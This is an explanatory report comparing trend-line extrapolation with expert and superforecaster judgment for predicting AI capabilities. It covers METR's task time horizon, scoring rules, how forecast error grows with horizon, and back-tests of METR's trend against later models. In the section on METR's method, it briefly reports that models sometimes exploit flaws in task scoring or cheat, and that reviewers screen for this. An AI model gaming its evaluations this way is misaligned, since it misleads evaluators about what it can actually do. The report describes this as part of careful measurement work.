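# Whether trend lines or experts forecast AI better, and at what horizon

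## Two ways of forecasting AI and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will first be able to do it. The two main methods are to fit a curve to measurements of AI over time and extend it, or to ask people who either know the subject or have a record of being right about other subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, divides the methods more finely, into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models built on computing power, and trend extrapolation. These still rely on trends, human judgment or both, since surveys, crowd forecasts and markets all collect judgment, and the computing-power models combine measured trends with human assumptions.

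The better method may depend on how far ahead one is forecasting. A trend line might be hard to improve on over six months but useless over thirty years. Expert judgment might also fail over thirty years, in which case it would never become more accurate than the trend line.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it to a later date. In AI the curve is often exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If the quantity is y₀ today and doubles every d months, the forecast for t months ahead is y₀ × 2^(t/d).

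Forecasters mostly extend three series. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Sarma and colleagues estimate that it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. Compute is an input, so a forecaster who wants to predict abilities still has to estimate how they depend on it. The second series, benchmark scores, measures abilities more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, the best models went from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. Since a percentage can't exceed 100, an exponential curve can't fit the scores for long. Scores near the top saturate, which means they are too close together to distinguish one model from another.

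The newest series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% task time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

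"Horizon" therefore has two meanings here. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, while the *task time horizon* is METR's measure of task length. Someone who extended METR's line from o3's release in April 2025 to April 2027 would have forecast a task time horizon of 110 × 2^(24/7) minutes, or about 20 hours, with a forecast horizon of two years. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the task time horizon as a measure of difficulty, so the model would not need to work for 20 hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

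### Asking people

A judgmental forecast is one that people make by weighing evidence. They may look at a trend line, but nothing binds them to it.

Organisers choose experts for their knowledge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes recruitment for LEAP, a monthly forecasting survey. The organisers invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies and research staff at policy institutes, and 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys. Respondents were not representative of those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the invited group and 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invited group and 8% of respondents. The organisers reweighted the answers to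 correct for this, and the main results hardly changed.

Superforecasters are people selected for the accuracy of their forecasts. The term comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% and belonged to the Good Judgment Project, one of five competing teams, according to *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper for the company that now sells their forecasts. Some later members earned the title in that company's open tournaments. Luck seems to explain only a small part of the superforecasters' results, though any top 2% includes some lucky people. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports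 a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and most superforecasters kept their rank.

Neither experts nor superforecasters were chosen for their record of forecasting AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts necessarily lack a track record on the arrival of human-level AI, and superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions about world politics. Researchers usually report a group's median forecast because it tends to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. A trend line may therefore be more accurate than the typical panelist but less accurate than the panel's median.

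### Level questions and date questions

LEAP panelists forecast what the highest score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be by certain dates. This is a level question, meaning that the forecaster gives a value for a fixed date. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters were instead given a fixed achievement, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had to forecast the year it would happen.

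On a smooth curve, a forecast of the level at a given date implies a forecast of the date for a given level, and vice versa, but the size of the date error depends on how fast the quantity grows. If a quantity doubles every d months, a forecast that is wrong about the level by a factor of k is wrong about the date by d × log₂k months. With METR's seven-month doubling, a forecast four times too low puts the date 14 months too late. For something that grows by 2% a year, a forecast 10% too low puts the date about five years too late. The same method can therefore look inaccurate on levels and fairly accurate on dates, or the reverse.

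Scoring date questions early also favors forecasters who expected fast progress, because questions about events that happen soon resolve first. When an AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, every forecaster who had named a later year was immediately shown to be wrong. If no AI had reached it, those who had named 2035 might have waited up to a decade to learn whether they were right.

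Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed date removes much of this problem, because the forecast can be scored on that date whether or not the event has happened. It also makes the question's exact terms matter. One LEAP question concerned the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, explains why he gave only 2% for 2027. His forecast depended almost entirely on the prize's rules. The institute that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication, so even a sound proof published in 2026 would come too late.

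### Absolute error, the Brier score and skill

The simplest score for a level question is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. For the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2027, Mayland's forecast was 2.2% and the median expert's was 7.3%. If the true figure is 4.5%, Mayland is off by 2.3 percentage points and the median expert by 2.8, so Mayland scores better. On a ratio scale, which suits exponential growth better, the median expert scores better, because that forecast is too high by a factor of 1.6 while Mayland's is too low by a factor of 2.0.

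The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For example, one forecaster might give an 80% chance that any model will pass 90% on some benchmark by December, and another might give 60%. They score 0.04 and 0.16 if a model passes, and 0.64 and 0.36 if none does. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

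The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability p but states q has an expected score of p(1−q)² + (1−p)q². The derivative with respect to q is 2(q−p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at q = p. For someone who believes 70%, the expected score is 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%.

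The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scoring on a different proper score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened (*Scores FAQ*). This score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then occurs has a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of −2.3. At 2%, the Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.96, but the log score drops to −3.9. At 0%, the log score is minus infinity.

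When the forecast is a quantity, LEAP's organisers often ask for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. They score each by how far it misses, weighting overshoots and undershoots according to the percentile. At the 25th percentile, an overshoot carries three times the penalty of an equally large undershoot. Forecasters therefore minimise their expected penalty by giving the value they believe the truth has a three-in-four chance of exceeding.

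A raw score is hard to interpret without a measure of the question's difficulty, so researchers compare it with the score of a simple baseline. This is commonly the no-change rule, under which the forecast is the latest value. Skill is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's error, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline and a negative number is worse. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of trips at the end of 2024. If the true figure for 2027 is 4.5%, the no-change rule misses by 4.23 points, and skill is 0.46 for Mayland and 0.34 for the experts. Claims that one group is "30% better" than another often rest on similar arithmetic. AI Impacts, for example, interpreted such figures from the Good Judgment Project as percentage reductions in Brier score.

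The no-change rule is easy to beat on a measure that doubles in seven months and hard to beat on one that hardly moves. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament against both this rule and an algorithm that extended the current trend. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters beat neither. The trend rule is the harder baseline to beat for fast-moving AI measures, so one of the two methods being compared becomes the baseline for the other.

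### Where the methods overlap

Mayland's 2.2% forecast for 2027 was itself a trend extrapolation. The organisers had supplied the 0.27% baseline, and after reading about the robotaxi company Waymo, he judged that yearly doubling was "not a bad starting point". Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.16%, and doubling it six times gives 17.28%, which match his forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He kept to the trend after considering factories, capital, regulators and how he might be wrong.

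LEAP shows its panelists historical figures wherever it has them, and the forecasters in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* say they start from past data and build statistical time-series models before they adjust anything. Comparing a panel with a trend line therefore largely tests the panel's adjustments. A tie wouldn't prove judgment useless, since knowing when not to adjust the trend also takes judgment.

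Trend forecasts depend just as much on human judgment, because someone has to choose the series, the starting year and the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth in the task time horizon may have sped up since 2024. If the doubling time were four months instead of seven, the forecast for April 2027 would be 117 hours instead of 20. The kind of task matters even more, since METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But as METR acknowledges, the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot rule one out.

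The choice of series is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself has said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so a gap in level is unsurprising. Naam's more serious criticism is that the internal figures also grow more slowly, though for OpenAI this is based only on June to October, a short period for judging a growth rate.

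Some tasks have no useful trend to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For tasks it can't do at all, such as much of robotics, a line through scores near zero might not reach the top for decades or centuries, and Erdil considers such a date meaningless. He would reason instead from what the human brain needs to perform the task. His historical examples are weaker than his argument, because the economists he criticises for treating AI as a "prediction machine" had extended a description of AI rather than a fitted curve. His alternative also relies on trends. He cites Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors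 on a chip.

### Waiting for the answer

Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute reported on accuracy, and the next batch can be scored in 2030. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The data series are also short. METR's begins in 2019, so by late 2026 it covered about seven separate one-year periods for testing a method, one five-year period and no ten-year period.

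Anyone can back-test a trend line by fitting a curve to data through 2021 and comparing its predictions with later data. These tests are biased, because whoever picks the series today knows which trends continued. AI researchers can't be tested this way because they already know what has happened since 2021, so evidence about human judgment has to come from forecasts written down at the time. AI forecasters can be back-tested if their access to information is restricted. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which they answer 1,907 already resolved questions using a frozen copy of the internet.

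Even when a forecast's date arrives, there may be no reliable measurement to score it against. METR's original trend implies 20 hours for April 2027, but METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Where hard data are missing, LEAP's organisers plan to ask panelists on the due date for their best estimate of the true value, so old opinions will be scored against newer ones. They also plan to check whether people who do well on short-range questions hold distinctive views about the long run. This check can identify whose long-range forecasts to trust only if accuracy at short forecast horizons carries over to long ones.

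## Why forecast errors grow with distance

A trend line's forecast for ten years ahead will usually be much further off than its forecast for next year. Part of the extra error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. The rest comes from a small error in the slope, which has ten times as much effect after ten years as after one. These two kinds of error grow at different rates. Whether a trend line and an expert panel can change rank as the forecast horizon changes depends on how much of each kind of error they have in common.

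### Accumulated shocks and a misjudged slope

Farmer and Lafond (*How predictable is technological progress?*, 2015) worked out how fast each part of the forecast error grows. They forecast the cost of technologies such as solar panels and transistors, but their formula suits anything that grows or shrinks roughly exponentially. They take the logarithm of the quantity, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and treat it as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². The series doesn't tend to return to its old line after a shock, so if a breakthrough puts AI half a year ahead of trend, the forecaster extends the line from the new level.

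The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so they estimate it as the average yearly change over the last m years. The values in between cancel out, so the estimate is the latest value minus the value m years earlier, divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift.

Two things can then go wrong. The next τ years bring τ new shocks, and because the shocks are independent their variances add up to σ²τ. The estimated drift is also off, because it averages over m past shocks, which gives it a variance of σ²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, so it contributes σ²τ²/m. The expected squared error is therefore

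σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term is larger at short forecast horizons, and the second, which comes from misjudging the slope, is larger at long ones. They are equal when the horizon τ equals m, the number of past changes used to estimate the slope. With five yearly changes, a misjudged slope becomes the main source of error in forecasts more than five years ahead.

Suppose the logarithms are to base 2, so one unit is one doubling, and let σ² be 0.5 and m be 5. One year ahead, the squared error is 0.5 from shocks plus 0.1 from the slope, or 0.6 in total. The square root of that is 0.77 doublings, so the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.7. Five years ahead, shocks and the slope contribute 2.5 each, and the typical error is a factor of 4.7. Ten years ahead, they contribute 5 and 10, and the typical error is a factor of about 15.

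Real errors will probably be larger. The forecaster has to estimate σ² from the same few years, and Farmer and Lafond show that this raises the expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 2 for five changes and 1.15 for sixteen. Shocks also tend to persist, with one good year following another, and this roughly doubled the squared errors in their data.

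Economic data give some support for modeling shocks as accumulating over long periods. Marginal Revolution's *Deflating macroeconomics?* (2026) quotes a study of ten macroeconomic variables in many countries. For variables that seem to have no fixed level to return to, a random walk gave reasonably well calibrated forecasts at both 10 and 25 years. Outcomes fell within the forecast ranges about as often as they should have, though such ranges can still be too wide to be useful.

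The formula also assumes a constant slope, and only then are more years of data always better. Take a forecaster with seven yearly changes who suspects that growth sped up three years ago. Using only the last three years raises the variance of the estimated slope from 0.07 to 0.17, because there are fewer shocks to average over. Using all seven mixes in four years of the old slope. With σ² at 0.5, the short window is better only if the slope changed by more than about 0.54 doublings a year. The forecaster has to judge whether it did from the same noisy data.

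### From levels to dates

Forecasts of METR's task time horizon diverge quickly when they assume different growth rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a doubling time of seven months, or 1.71 doublings a year. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 131 days for models since 2023, or 2.79 doublings a year. Two trend lines that start from the same point and grow at these rates differ by a factor of 2.1 after one year and 41 after five. Even rounding matters over five years. METR's revised estimate for the whole series since 2019 is 196 days, which it also describes as seven months. Using 196 days for the slower line reduces the five-year gap to a factor of 25.

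The gap between the lines looks much smaller when measured in time. The faster line reaches the slower line's five-year level after 37 months. If the faster line is right, the slower line's five-year forecast is 41 times too low, but its date for reaching that level is only 23 months too late. The error in time is larger if the slower line is right: the level the faster line predicts for five years would really take a little over eight. The ratio between the lines is the same in both cases, but each doubling takes 4.3 months in the first case and 7 in the second.

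An error in measuring AI's current ability shifts a forecast date by a fixed amount, so METR worries relatively little about measuring the exact level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out that if all of METR's measurements were off by a factor of ten, the arrival date of a given ability would move by only about two years. METR puts the usual error bars on a single model at roughly a factor of two in each direction, which moves the date by about seven months either way if the doubling time is seven months. Requiring more reliability also shifts the date by a fixed amount. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI will take 14 months, or two doublings, to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

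An error in slope, unlike an error in level, grows with the length of the forecast. If the doubling time is really 10% longer than the forecaster thinks, a forecast one year ahead is about five weeks early, and a forecast ten years ahead is a year early. Knowing the slope well therefore matters more for long forecasts than knowing the level well, and the slope seems to be the more certain of the two in METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. A systematic error in those times could move the task time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, shifting forecast dates by about eight months, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could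 make the doubling time itself wrong.

Converting a level error into a date error works only if the series is still rising at a known rate. If AI stalled permanently at half the forecast level, the forecast would be too high by a factor of only two, but AI would never reach the forecast level.

### Percentage scores need a logistic scale

The formula above assumes that a typical shock is the same size at every level of the series. Taking logarithms makes this roughly true for a quantity that can grow without limit, but not for benchmark scores, which stop at 100%.

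The usual remedy is to work with odds. A score of p has odds of p/(1−p), and the logistic scale is the logarithm of the odds. Going from 2% to 4% about doubles the odds of a correct answer, from 1:49 to 1:24. The odds also roughly double from 10% to 19%, from 50% to 67%, and from 96% to 98%, so all four steps are about the same length on the logistic scale. Steady progress on that scale traces an S-shaped curve in percentages, slow at first, fastest at 50%, and slow again near the top.

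The choice of scale can affect a forecast more than the data does. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Five years later, a straight line through those two points reaches 14%, an exponential reaches an impossible 128%, and a logistic curve reaches 60%.

METR's measure rests on the same idea. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The leading models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 1 on the longer ones, so the odds on a given task roughly double each time the time horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every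 seven months, the success rate on a task that a model completes half the time today would rise to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% at seven-month intervals. The gains in percentage points shrink, so someone who plotted only the percentages might wrongly report a slowdown.

Logistic scaling exaggerates noise near 0% and 100%. For example, getting 99 questions out of 100 right instead of 98 doubles the odds. It also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, scores will level off near 95% and the fitted curve will overshoot. METR notes that percentage scores are hard to extrapolate when some questions are impossible or when the questions cluster at a few difficulty levels.

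Task length isn't a perfectly even scale of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI well overall, but with a kink between about 2 and 30 minutes. Doubling task length within that range may change difficulty by a different amount than doubling it above that range, so some of the apparent changes in METR's slope could come from the scale.

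### When judges could overtake a trend line

Forecast errors can grow with distance without one method overtaking the other. Suppose people forecasting by judgment know the latest value but misjudge the slope by β doublings a year. Their expected squared error at horizon τ is σ²τ + β²τ², compared with σ²τ + σ²τ²/m for the trend line. The first terms cancel because the same future shocks affect both forecasts, so the method with the smaller slope error is more accurate at every horizon.

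If σ²/m is still 0.1 and β is 1, which is roughly the difference between METR's seven-month and 131-day trends, the trend line is more accurate at both one year and fifty years.

A crossover requires a source of error that hurts the trend line more as the forecast horizon lengthens, and trend breaks are the obvious candidate. In an illustrative model with invented numbers, breaks arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and each changes the slope by a random amount with mean zero and variance δ². If the forecast horizon is τ years, a break u years into the forecast moves the outcome by the change in slope times τ − u, the number of years remaining. Squaring this effect and integrating over all possible break dates gives an extra expected squared error of λδ²τ³/3. Because this term grows with the cube of τ, it eventually exceeds every other source of error.

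This also happens when the slope changes gradually. The textbook section *Forecasting with ETS models* gives the error variance for a standard method in which both the level and the slope shift a little every period. Over long distances, the largest term in that variance also grows as one third of the cube of the distance. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that a changing drift could make squared errors grow faster than the square of the distance, though they saw no sign of this in their own data up to 20 years ahead.

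If the extra error falls only on the trend line, the two methods are equally accurate at

τ* = 3(β² − σ²/m)/(λδ²).

Let β be 1, σ²/m be 0.1 and λ be 0.2 (one break every five years on average). If a typical break changes the slope by one doubling a year (δ = 1), judges overtake the trend line after 13.5 years. If a typical break is twice as large, they overtake it after 3.4 years. The size of breaks matters so much because the formula squares it.

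It is doubtful that the breaks should be added only to the trend line's error. Someone forecasting in 2026 doesn't automatically know about a break that will come in 2031. The judges would have to foresee the date and size of every break for their error to keep growing only as τ². If they foresee none, the extra term is added to both errors and cancels in the comparison, so the trend line is again more accurate at every horizon.

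Between these extremes, the result depends on how many real breaks the judges catch and how many false ones they predict. A false alarm adds as much error to their forecast as a missed break of the same size. Suppose a real break happens every five years, and the judges catch half of them but also predict one false break every twenty years. The false alarms cancel half of the benefit, so the judges avoid only a quarter of the error that breaks cause, and the crossover comes four times later.

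| Typical change in slope at a break | Judges escape all of the error from breaks | They escape a quarter | They escape none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling a year | 13.5 years | 54 years | never |
| 2 doublings a year | 3.4 years | 13.5 years | never |

Experts can improve a forecast by predicting a change in trend even if they get its timing wrong. If they expect the slope to change by one doubling a year but place the change two years too late, their forecast ends up two doublings off, and the error then stops growing. The error of a trend line that leaves out the change grows by another doubling every year. Predicting that a trend will break around 2030 could therefore be valuable for a forecast about 2045, even though it would be of little use for one about 2031.

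The model also overstates the trend line's accuracy, because it assumes that breaks happen only after the forecast. Earlier breaks mix old growth rates into the estimated slope, which adds λδ²m/3 to its variance. In the example with smaller breaks, this raises the variance from 0.1 to 0.43 and moves the crossover from 13.5 years to 8.5. With the larger breaks, it raises the variance to 1.43, above the judges' variance of 1, so the trend line is never more accurate than the judges. But the judges have to learn the current slope from the same history, and repeated breaks make that harder for them too. Holding β at 1 while breaks become larger or more frequent therefore probably overstates the judges' accuracy.

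Even if experts do overtake trend lines at long horizons, that might not show that judgment beats statistics, because a statistical method does not have to extend the latest slope forever. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie developed a method that flattens erratic trends as the forecast horizon lengthens. On 1,001 series, it was more accurate than extending a straight line, particularly at long horizons. Experts who beat a straight line at ten years may simply have expected growth to slow, which a formula can also do. Flattening the trend would not help in the model above, where breaks speed growth up as often as they slow it down, but it helps where trends tend to weaken. A fair test of long-range judgment would therefore compare experts with a damped trend as well as a straight line.

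### The first few months

Judges may also be more accurate at the shortest horizons, for a different reason. AI measurements jump when a company releases a new model, and a trend line contains no information about which models are nearly finished. People at the company may know the release date and some of the scores, and outsiders can read announcements and try early versions, so for a short time these people know part of what the formula treats as random shock.

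Suppose the judges in the model know exactly where the series will be in three months. They make no error until then, and their errors build up only from that point. With the same numbers as before, they forecast better than the trend line for about eight months. After that, the error from their misjudged slope outweighs the advantage of knowing the first three months. If they also foresee every break, and breaks are small, they become more accurate again after about 13 years, so the trend line is ahead only in between.

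However, a forecaster who knows about a release can still get its measured value wrong. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A forecast that matched the old figure exactly would have been 0.63 doublings too low, or more than four months of progress at the seven-month rate. In the example above, two months of shocks typically add up to only 0.29 doublings. At such short forecast horizons, a change in how METR measures can matter more than the choice between a trend line and an expert.

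## Tests of benchmark and task-length trends on later data

METR published its first trend line for the task time horizon in March 2025, so anyone can now compare its forecasts with twenty months of newer models. METR has changed its tasks twice since then, which complicates the comparison. The first change alone made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster. Other researchers have back-tested trends in benchmark scores.

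### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in the first two versions of the task set a program could check every answer. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

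These times are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the set METR adopted in January 2026 had no usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, the people METR hires are new to each project and probably take longer than someone who does the work every day. Biases that affect all tasks alike shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

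METR then runs each AI model six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time people need, in minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 4.9 and β is 0.7, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. That model would have a 67% chance on a task half as long and 33% on one twice as long.

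A 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found the same pattern across models in their October 2026 reanalysis. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeating a run therefore adds little information, and the precision of a time horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has.

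Finally, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their time horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential.

### How the doubling time changed

METR's first task-length trend line, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. Only six models supported the suggestion that this had shortened to between three and five months in 2024. Five months later, the evidence of a speed-up was still ambiguous. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, and thought progress was probably only somewhat faster than before.

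In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its measure. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. This raised the total from 170 to 228. METR gives these doubling times for the two versions, with confidence intervals where it calculated them:

| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
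|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster for later starting dates in both versions, so the new tasks did not create the acceleration, but they did make it look stronger. Estimated time horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 and rose for the leading models of 2025, which steepened the line. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

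Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new set of tasks, TH2, in November 2026. Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months, or 110 days. News reports compared this with four months on the older chart. That figure roughly matches version 1.1's estimate for models since 2023, not the seven months estimated in March 2025. Since 110 days lies between version 1.1's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, it is weak evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

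### Grading the early forecasts

The newest model on METR's first chart, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in version 1.1. The table projects that value forward with a doubling every seven months, METR's main estimate, and every four months, the middle of the faster range. The last row treats the "work week" in Faisal's account of the November results as 40 hours.

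| Later model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1.7 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| Best models in November 2026 | 20.8 | 7.9 hours | 37 hours | about 40 hours |

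The seven-month forecasts are too low every time, and the shortfall grows from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 5. A poor starting value could explain only part of this. The confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs up to 106 minutes, and starting there would raise every forecast by a factor of 1.8. That would close the gap for o3 but not for the models of 2026, so the slope must also have been too shallow. The seven-month line reaches 40 hours in about April 2028, more than 16 months late.

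Even so, the slow line was much better than assuming no change, which would have been 40 times too low by November 2026. The slow line's skill relative to the no-change rule, measured in doublings, is 0.56. The four-month line was never off by more than a factor of 1.7, but choosing it in March 2025 meant relying on six models rather than on six years of data.

In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at about 40. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small, since the best models had reached about 40 hours by November.

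Extending the line from Opus 4.5 to 20 November 2026 gives 19 hours at version 1.1's rate since 2019, 36 hours at the rate since 2023, and 89 hours at the rate since 2024. The rate since 2023 gave the best forecast. The rate since 2019 included too much slow growth from before the change, and the rate since 2024 relied too heavily on a few fast months. This is one outcome, measured on a different set of tasks, so it can't establish that three years is generally the right length of history.

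### When the tasks run out

When the best models can do nearly every task, the logistic curve has few failures to fit, and it may cross 50% at a task length longer than most of the tasks in the set. Version 1.1 doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Adding the longer tasks still reduced the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

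The improvement didn't last long. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. It excludes the seven-month forecast of 3.1 hours but fits forecasts of both 7 and 50 hours. A trend line can therefore become impossible to grade just as its forecasts start to diverge from competing forecasts.

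TH2 includes much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for them are estimates. If so, a forecast of the time horizon in 2027 will partly be a forecast of how long METR's experts think the tasks would take.

A doubling in task length might also add a different amount of difficulty when tasks are longer. Difficulty for AI is nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the current range, which ends at about 30 hours, should follow the same line. Difficulty could level off again, letting AI move quickly to longer tasks, or it could rise steeply, which would look like a slowdown in AI progress.

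They also tested their own estimates against a version of METR's method. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each statistical model on four groups and predicted the AI models' success on the fifth. Both of their new statistical models had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy, and most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Because the test used unseen tasks rather than later dates, it supports their way of measuring AI models but doesn't show that anyone can forecast how the next one will perform.

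They also estimated each AI model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published series almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where "hours of human work" is a poor description of it.

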